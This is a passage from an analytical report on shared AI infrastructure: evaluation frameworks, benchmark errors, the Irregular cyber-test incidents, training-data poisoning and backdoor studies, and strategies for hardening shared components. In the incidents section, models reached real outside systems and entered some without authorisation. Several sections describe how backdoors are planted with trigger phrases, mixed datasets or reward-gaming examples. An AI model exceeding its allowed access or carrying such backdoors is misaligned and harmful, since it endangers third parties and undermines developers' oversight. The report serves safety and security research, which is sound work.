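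Each method is a reasonable way to read a model's choice, but LLaMA 65B's scores varied by about 15 points across them, enough to change the ranking. Falcon 40B scored higher than LLaMA 65B on EleutherAI's harness and lower on the other two.

EleutherAI's programmers then changed the harness to follow the original method, so everyone who updated it got the correction. But, as with the gaps between inference engines, people noticed the problem only because they had other results to compare.

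### Errors in widely used agent benchmarks

Agreement between frameworks doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. This is a particular problem for agent benchmarks, which give a model a task and use a program to check the result. A task may have many correct solutions, and the program has to accept all of them and reject everything else.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in several popular benchmarks for AI agents. For example, τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. In some tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, so the checking program passes it if the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that design errors in agent benchmarks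 can make a model's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms.

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after paying programmers to check a larger set. Several frontier labs then reported their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores. It had re-examined 138 of the problems and found flaws in the tests or instructions for at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose those 138 because its models often failed them. But 82 problems are 16% of the full 500, so a model that wrote correct code every time could have scored well below 100%.

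All the labs used the same faulty tests, so the benchmark may still have ranked their models in roughly the right order while understating what they could do. Such an understatement would be a serious error in a test of dangerous abilities, because a lab often wants to know whether a model has passed some fixed level, which a ranking doesn't show.

### How Inspect spread

Before frameworks such as Inspect became common, many organisations wrote their own versions of the same tests. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that this led to duplicated work and little peer review. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, was meant to let the organisations work on them together in one place. The institute started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It had dozens of tests at first and now has more than 200. Inspect itself has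 grown from over 50 contributors to over 240.

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for behaviour such as deception, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework when it began a three-month trial of Inspect. It then gave up its own framework and decided to build all new tests on Inspect. METR, another independent evaluator, has built an open-source platform on Inspect for running tests on rented computers. The UK AI Security Institute reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

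It is harder to establish whether frontier labs use Inspect themselves. Allaire wrote that frontier labs were among the contributors, again without naming any. A contribution may be a small fix by a single engineer, so it doesn't show that a lab uses Inspect to decide which models are safe to release. Inspect can also test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but that doesn't show that these companies use it.

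Anthropic's own software is better evidence. In October 2025, the company released Petri, an open-source tool that runs on Inspect. Most benchmarks have a fixed list of questions, whereas a Petri user writes a short description of a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud at work. One model, the auditor, then plays the people and tools in that situation over a long conversation with the model being tested. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic published Petri with 111 of these descriptions and tried it on 14 frontier models.

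Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute and Anthropic have therefore each built on the other's software. This saves both work but makes the institute's tests slightly less independent of Anthropic's. For example, if two organisations use the same model as the judge, both will miss whatever that model tends to overlook.

A fault in Inspect could affect the frontier labs even if none of them ran it. The outside evaluators METR, Apollo and the institute all test the labs' models, so the fault could distort their findings about several labs.

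### The case for and against common tests

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why an organisation might give up its own tools. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners that used other frameworks. With a common framework, two teams can run each other's tests, compare their code and discuss methods in the same terms. They can also share the work of building difficult components, such as secure sandboxes, which every evaluator needs but few can build well alone.

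Common tests also make results easier to compare. If two labs report scores from the same version of a test with the same settings, a difference between the scores is more likely to come from the models. If a regulator received the two scores from the MMLU case, 63.6% and 48.8%, from different labs, it could not tell whether one model was better or the labs had used different programs.

Allaire argues that peer review catches errors more easily in one public version, which many people read and run, than in dozens of private ones. Whoever finds an error can also fix it for everyone. Public tests do get this kind of scrutiny. For example, outsiders found the flaw in τ-bench.

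Apollo also listed four disadvantages. It would have less control over the design, the software would be more complicated than it needed, new features would take longer to arrive, and converting its old tests would take weeks of work and introduce new bugs. It decided to switch partly because Inspect's developers had often answered its questions within hours and added features overnight. Apollo expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years. An organisation that adopts a shared framework also relies on the people who maintain it.

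The main objection to common tests is that a flaw in one can affect every developer who uses it. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous ability, and four developers have each built a model with that ability. If each developer uses a different test and the tests fail independently, the chance that all four models pass is one in 10,000. If they all use the same test, and its design causes it to miss the ability, the chance is 10%. The developers may also become more confident because each can see that the others got the same result.

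As with the ten developers' failures, the shared test is still the better choice if a single dangerous release would be a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the four models passes is 10% with the shared test, compared with about 34% with independent tests.

The danger also depends on what the developers share. A lab that writes private questions and runs them in Inspect still relies on Inspect's scoring functions and sandboxes, but any gaps in the questions are its own. Labs that take their questions from Inspect Evals share those gaps too. When labs hire the same company to design and run their tests, they also share its staff, its computers and its mistakes in setting them up.

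### The Irregular incidents

The company Irregular tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, usually before their release. It builds simulated computer networks and gives the model a target to break into. Labs often switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it could do without them. Protecting people outside the test then depends heavily on keeping the simulated network isolated.

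In 2026, Irregular ran some of these tests on machines that the labs believed were offline but that had internet access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached outside organisations' systems through these machines and entered some of them without authorisation.

| Developer | What it has confirmed | First made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, in seven test runs | 30 July |
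| OpenAI | An incident involving an outside website | 4 August |
| Meta | An incident involving one outside service | 5 August |
| Google | Access to three companies' systems in May | 18 September |

The evidence for this case is unusually good because the labs' own statements agree on the main cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. OpenAI (2026) attributes its incident to a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement reported by The News. Google's confirmation came after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Willison (2026).

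In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave much the same explanation. He said the company hadn't configured the isolation controls for the tests, and that it corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

Irregular's second mistake was to give an invented company in one test a name that matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for this but missed this little-known address. The name would have done no harm on an isolated network, because a model could not have reached the real site. Together, the two mistakes gave models from several labs the same wrong target.

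The companies disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it reported in July, and the coincidence of names explains only one of them. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how Irregular set up its environments generally, so correcting one scenario would not have been enough. Each company has a reason to prefer its own version, but Anthropic's account is more detailed, and its later investigation again attributed the incidents to separate scenarios.

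The environment was not the only cause. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also behaved badly, but it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The shared environment therefore best explains why the same kind of incident occurred at four competing companies.

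Isolation can also fail without a mistake by a shared evaluator. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's models got out of the company's own research environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### How the warning travelled

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. The incident did not involve Irregular, but it led Anthropic to check its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic started on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The full review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500.

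Anthropic told Irregular, a supplier it shared with its competitor OpenAI, on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in an incident too. OpenAI had warned the public about a different problem eight days earlier, and that warning probably led to it learning about this one. Google also learned of its incidents in July, according to Willison.

Because Irregular served all four labs, one lab's review was enough to expose a problem at the others. A developer that had built its own test environment could have read about the Hugging Face incident and checked its records, as Anthropic did, but its findings would not have led directly to the same fault at other companies. The repair also reached all the labs at once. Irregular disabled the affected test and later cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the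 matter quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

The public learned much more slowly. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's part became public only on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's report. Google said it hadn't considered the incidents serious enough to announce because its model had done no harm to the companies. Irregular said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements.

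Such confidentiality is normal between a supplier and its customers, and labs might refuse to let outsiders test unreleased models without it. But it meant other evaluators and the public could not tell how many developers the fault had affected. The organisations whose systems the models had entered were even less likely to know. Neither of the first two Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine independently. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.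 The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident shows that the fault, or one like it, had existed for at least six months before anyone reported it.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Part of the explanation is that the incidents were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and each of four labs ordered 5,000 simulations, a given lab's records would have about a 39% chance of containing an incident, so a careful lab could easily read every transcript and find nothing. The four labs' combined records would have about an 86% chance of containing one.

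Irregular was the only company with access to all four labs' tests, which made it best placed to notice a rare fault. But its logs are full of attacks, because the purpose of the test is to attack the simulated network. Standard monitoring software flags nearly all of them, so someone has to work out which attacks have left the simulation. Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

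Engineers could have avoided the problem by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the tests started. This simpler check takes seconds and doesn't depend on what the model does later. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

Each lab therefore had a chance to catch its supplier's mistake, but none did until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. This suggests the labs' own checks were a weak second safeguard. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the labs hadn't monitored the tests in real time. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also raises questions about Meta's monitoring and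 its process for approving tests with weaker safeguards, even though Irregular had made the configuration mistake.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that monitoring can shorten such failures. On 25 July, the institute began a test in which it deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It later identified 19 cases in which a model had gone beyond what the test allowed. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had made a different mistake by not telling the models how they could use the internet, but it discovered the problem in three days without a warning from another organisation.

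### Changes to the tests

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that labs and security companies were reconsidering how they run cyber tests. The safest option is to keep every test offline. Irregular argues that offline tests can be less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, and that a lab relying on an unrealistic test might release a model that is more dangerous than it appears. Anthropic and OpenAI also see a trade-off between realism and safety.

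Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to meet conditions before they test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI plans to develop common practices with other labs, evaluators and government institutes, and Irregular is preparing a public guide to isolating tests. A mistake in shared rules would affect every evaluator that adopts them, so each lab would still have reason to do its own check of the connection.

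The incidents exposed a gap in the content of Anthropic's tests as well as in their isolation. Its checks before release had not revealed that its models might behave this way. Anthropic had never given the models a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its intended limits and contained mixed evidence about whether the targets were real. It has since added one to its tests. It has also published the transcript of the incident that worried it most, so other developers can look for the same gap in their own tests.

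## Common datasets and pretrained models

Irregular could protect all its customers by changing how it set up its test machines. A mistake in shared training data is harder to undo, because correcting the dataset leaves existing models unchanged. During training, each document slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later documents change the same weights again, so developers can't simply subtract one document's effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that removing a flaw introduced during pretraining may require training a new model from scratch.

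Developers who choose different text datasets may still train on the same web pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies 97% of the documents in the open dataset Dolma 3 and all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. These figures describe only open datasets, and frontier labs' own crawlers may collect different pages.

### Links whose contents change

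Dataset poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the resulting models behave. Most early research assumed that an attacker could do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do it.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images separately, and the images at those addresses may have changed since the list was made. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses, and the dataset will still pair them with the original captions.

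Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image lists. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, but an attack could need far fewer. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image.

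The researchers also bought some of the expired domain names, served no images from them, and watched for requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign of such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

The researchers proposed that publishers include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Users can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets in the study now include hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had received. This one change to a shared tool made the defence available to most of the people downloading these datasets, but it works only if the publisher supplies hashes and the user checks them. Three datasets released after the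 first version of the study had no hashes.

The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who applied the check would lose two-thirds of the dataset. As with weights-only loading, people may reject a safeguard that takes away something they need.

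Publishing a fixed copy of the data avoids changing links but also preserves mistakes. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism quickly, but if Wikipedia copies the page for its regular snapshot first, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Ignoring obstacles such as account bans, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and recommended delaying each snapshot's release so that editors' corrections could be added.

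### LAION-5B

A matching hash shows only that an image is the one the publisher originally recorded. It offers no protection if the original was harmful, which was the problem with LAION-5B. The non-profit LAION built this list of more than 5.8 billion image links from Common Crawl, and Stability AI used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION's dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel and his colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory used software to compare the images' fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, without looking at the images themselves, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, 1,008 of them externally confirmed, whereas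 heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives a figure of 1,673. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it, but its filters missed these links.

LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to delete their copies. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which it prepared with Stanford and two child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). They removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is about one link in every 2.6 million.

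LAION could take down its list, but other people had already downloaded the list, the images or both. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that open datasets are hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts the images. People with old copies can use the new release to find and delete the bad entries, but each of them has to do this separately.

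Some owners may not have realised that the warning applied to them. Carlini and colleagues had noticed that people seldom downloaded the largest image lists whole and more often used smaller, separately named datasets drawn from them. Copied code poses a similar problem, since a warning about vLLM doesn't mention SGLang. The Stanford researchers therefore asked anyone who had built a dataset from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, as Fortune (2023) reported.

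They also called on websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to Global Village Space. The removal stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies or models fine-tuned from them. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* found that even removing pictures of children from the training data gives only limited protection against the use of a model to generate CSAM.

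### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of malicious samples to poison a model, regardless of how much data it is trained on. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, were testing the earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

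Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The additional clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

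The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

A harder behaviour needs many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer, then gave the models realistic post-training on clean data. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never produced the command. The researchers ran each combination of model size and trigger only once, so a rare success is still possible.

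Larger amounts of poison did survive. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a less effective trigger, the figure was 10.5%. In a single run with that trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no sign of the poisoning.

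The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour measured before post-training, and isn't a general threshold. The evidence against relying on a model's size for protection is stronger, because Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poisoned text. But their largest model had 4 billion weights and the largest in the 2025 study had 13 billion, both far smaller than frontier models.

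Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. Their poisoned text had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models preferred the favoured company when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned.

| Model | Clean, after pretraining | Poisoned, after pretraining | Clean, after fine-tuning | Poisoned, after fine-tuning |
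|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias from the larger model but only about 60% of it from the smaller one. The two studies' results may differ because clean conversations change how a model answers ordinary questions, while a backdoor can remain because its trigger never appears in those conversations.

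Poison can also lower a model's general quality, and then its share of the data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with the corrupted share, a should normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with the size of the model and how long it had trained. Adding clean data therefore helps against general damage, but by an amount that developers can't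 yet predict from one model to the next.

### Datasets that seem harmless on their own

Developers usually combine datasets from several sources. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can make a poisoned dataset more dangerous.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A model trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

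Their explanation is that a model can't tell from the first dataset whether German goes with the name Michael or with the number task. Every list involves both, so the model can link German to the number task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which makes the name the better explanation.

The effect also appeared with more worrying data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a task's grading rules, each paired with an instruction asking only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Misalignment did not rise under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

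Backdoors that appear only after poisoned data is mixed with clean data are a particular problem for shared datasets. A publisher could train a model on a dataset, find nothing wrong and release the dataset, and the backdoor might appear only when another developer adds their own clean examples. Clarke and colleagues tested this on language models with at most about 8 billion weights. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, so a random mixture of datasets may be less risky than their experiments suggest.

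### Shared filters and safety data

Datasets can spread safeguards too. If a publisher filters out harmful or low-quality text, everyone who trains on the dataset benefits without repeating the work.

Graf and colleagues measured how well the public filters behind Dolma 3 would block poisoned comments on web pages. They worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters then let through 5.5% of the pages with those comments. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker would have to try to poison nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset.

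The filters rejected almost 95% of the poisoned pages, but they also rejected 92.8% of similar pages with their original comments, so they were not detecting the poison. They rate the quality of a whole page, so a short planted comment on a good page can pass. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed the gibberish attacks that the researchers tried, but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

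Graf and colleagues suggest improving filters by treating a page's comments separately from its main text, or removing them. If the maintainers of a popular dataset did this, many developers would get the protection automatically by training on the next version.

Preference data is a more direct way to share safety work. It consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one people preferred. Developers use it to train models to give the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a public preference dataset covering helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who uses it gets thousands of human judgements without paying people to make them.

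Hu and colleagues used HH-RLHF for the safety part of their post-training. They first trained their models on about 15,000 of the preferred answers, then on 9,369 pairs that had passed an automated safety filter. The second stage hardly affected the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the stronger trigger fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The dataset's examples teach a model how to respond to harmful requests and never include the trigger, so this result doesn't show that the dataset fails at its purpose. But developers who rely on the same safety examples will also share the gaps in those examples, much as models trained on the same records tended to fail the same people.

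Test creators need to keep their questions out of training data, because if a model has been trained on the answers, its score is a poor measure of its ability. Some creators put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search, and it misses questions copied to another website without the string. It works best if the maintainers of shared filters include the search by default.

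### Flaws passed on through pretrained models

Many developers skip pretraining and fine-tune a model that someone else has published. They inherit its weights, including any effects of bad training data, and may never see the original dataset. Ma and colleagues found that a few popular models can have a very large number of models derived from them.

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged by January 2026. They found references to flagged models in thousands of code repositories, and also looked for them in software packages, other models, and Spaces (small applications that people run on Hugging Face).

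| Where the flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 further models |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

Some of these uses are harmless. The model with the most references in code is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The most common real example is the text classifier with 24 descendants mentioned earlier, which appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. One repository belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool that uses the classifier in its Hugging Face plugin and distributes the code in ready-made packages. People who install these packages may not know that they include code that uses the classifier, or that a scanner has flagged the classifier.

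Fine-tuning seems to pass on relatively few of the known flaws. Of the 419 models built on flagged ones, 43 (10.3%) were flagged themselves. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most flagged models probably didn't inherit the problem. These figures could be too low, because the database had no scan results for many descendants and some developers don't record which model they started from.

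The study mostly measures the spread of unsafe files, not harmful behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues looked closely at 289 of the models. The scanner had flagged 237 for code that could run while the model loads, 59 for code that could run while it is in use, and none for a backdoor. Some models had been flagged for both kinds of code.

When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model and saves the result as a safetensors file, the new file doesn't include any malicious loading code from the original. But the new weights retain most of what the model had already learned, so a backdoor from poisoned training data could remain, and a scanner that looks only for dangerous code would not detect it.

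## Hardening, diversifying or isolating shared components

Developers can reduce the risks of a shared component by hardening it so that it fails less often, spreading their use over several components so that one failure affects fewer developers, or isolating it so that a failure does less damage. These strategies require the same engineers and money, and the best choice depends on the kind of failure the developers most want to avoid.

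### The leverage argument

The case for hardening is that one repair can protect people who do nothing themselves, as PyTorch's safer loading default did. Someone with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on shared components where one change alters the practice of many developers. This argument holds only if many developers use the component and take its updates, the safe setting stays in place despite pressure for speed, and the maintainers are competent and trustworthy.

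Funders may protect frontier labs more reliably by hardening general-purpose software than by hardening an inference engine such as vLLM. Frontier labs may run private engines, so hardening vLLM could have no effect on them, but they still use other shared software. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the more than 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned for vulnerabilities underpin much of its own infrastructure, as well as much of the internet. The flaws that Anthropic (2026) has since published from its scanning are in programs such as the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL.

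Many users never get updates because they have pinned an old version or copied the code. A new default still stops the problem from growing, since it covers new installations and new files, but it doesn't help anyone who copied the code.

Users may also switch off a safe setting that slows them down or breaks something. Flair's developers did this with weights-only loading, and SGLang's installation examples opened its scheduler to the network. Maintainers can avoid this by making the safe option the faster one, as with safetensors, but that isn't always possible. Checking who sent each message, for example, takes extra work and gives the user no visible benefit.

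The premise about maintainers is the hardest to defend, because when a shared component becomes a successful leverage point, more people depend on the same few maintainers. LiteLLM's staff left an exposed master key active for months, and SGLang's maintainers did not answer several vulnerability reports. But a developer who avoids a shared component has to trust a private team instead, and that team must keep up with repairs indefinitely.

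AI coding agents have made private replacements much cheaper to write, but apparently not to maintain. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses an attempt to replace curl, the widely used data-transfer program whose development Stenberg leads. Someone spent $8,600 having AI agents translate it into the memory-safe language Rust. The translation took about three weeks and lacks the roughly 200 bug fixes that curl's developers made in that time. Stenberg thinks Rust would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities they had confirmed in curl during 2026. He is defending his own project, and his estimate assumes that a rewrite would repeat the mistakes behind the other 67. That is plausible for a translation of the original code but less so for a program designed from scratch.

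### How much riskier a private alternative may be

The model of ten developers can show when private alternatives are worth having. Suppose all ten use a component with a 5% chance of failing each year, and its failure affects all of them. Each could instead use a private alternative that fails independently with probability q.

If a single failure anywhere is the disaster, such as the theft of dangerous information that all ten hold, the private alternatives are better only if

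1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ < 0.05

This requires q to be below 0.51%, so each private alternative must be about ten times as safe as the shared component. If the disaster happens only when all ten fail together, the condition is

q¹⁰ < 0.05

Now q can be as high as 74%, nearly 15 times the risk of the shared component.

| What counts as the disaster | Highest yearly risk at which private alternatives still pay | Compared with the shared component |
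|---|---|---|
| Any one developer fails | 0.51% | One tenth |
| Harm grows in proportion to the number of failures | 5% | Equal |
| At least five fail | 22% | 4.4 times |
| All ten fail | 74% | 14.8 times |

A 74% risk would be unacceptable in practice, since seven or eight developers would fail in a typical year. The number means only that poor private alternatives can still keep all the developers from failing at once. Preventing every failure requires extremely good alternatives. By Stenberg's estimate, a Rust version of curl would still have 83% of the original's flaws. The number of flaws doesn't directly measure the probability of failure, but such a rewrite is unlikely to be ten times as safe.

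The model overstates the benefit of diversity because it assumes that programs fail independently. In both experiments on separately written programs, the programs often made the same mistakes. If ten private programs have a 5% chance of sharing an exploitable mistake, replacing the common component with them does not make a simultaneous failure less likely, however good the programs are otherwise. Ten developers might come close to this situation if they all asked the same AI model to write their replacements.

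Hardening a shared component changes how it compares with private alternatives most when any single failure is a disaster. If better maintenance cut the shared component's risk from 5% to 1%, each private alternative would need a risk below 0.1% to be safer. If only a failure of all ten matters, that limit would fall only from 74% to 63%.

Isolation puts a barrier between the component and anything valuable. An operator might block an inference engine's outgoing connections or run a security scanner where it can't read passwords. If a barrier stops nine out of ten break-ins and all ten developers still use the shared component with the 5% risk, the result depends on whether they also share the barrier.

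| Barrier | At least one developer suffers harm | All ten suffer harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Ten separate barriers that fail independently | 3.3% | Practically 0 |
| One shared design that holds everywhere or nowhere | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Separate barriers nearly eliminate simultaneous harm and don't require anyone to write a second inference engine. But one well-tested barrier that everyone uses is better for preventing a single disastrous failure, because ten different barriers give an attacker ten chances to find a weak one.

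Isolation works against malicious releases as well as accidental flaws. In March 2026, the attack would not have spread from Trivy to LiteLLM if the scanning step had been unable to read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. But some components need access to what an attacker wants. A gateway can't work without keys to the model providers, so an operator can only limit what each key allows and how long it lasts. Operators can also set up a barrier wrongly, as Irregular did, so they need to test it.

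These results support different strategies for different layers. Compilers, training frameworks and file formats are hard to replace, so hardening them usually makes more sense than duplicating them. A second inference engine or evaluation framework is more useful, because developers can compare its results with the original's and customers may need a backup. Any component that holds credentials for several other systems needs to be isolated, whichever other strategy a developer chooses.

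### When to install an update

Users get hardened versions of software through updates, but malicious releases can reach them the same way. According to Anti-Abuse, Anthropic has advised organisations to shorten the time between testing a fix and deploying it, because attackers will soon have models that are good at finding flaws. The LiteLLM attacks, however, suggest waiting before installing new releases. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within three hours in March and within two hours in October, so a company that only installed releases at least three days old would have avoided both attacks.

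A three-day wait doesn't stop every attack. The false torchtriton package in 2022 was available for about five days, long enough to reach some people who had waited. Waiting also relies on other people to find the malware. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* repeats AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that people discovered the March attack only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. If every company had waited three days, that crash might have come three days later. Security companies that inspect new packages reduce this problem, but they may miss well-hidden malware.

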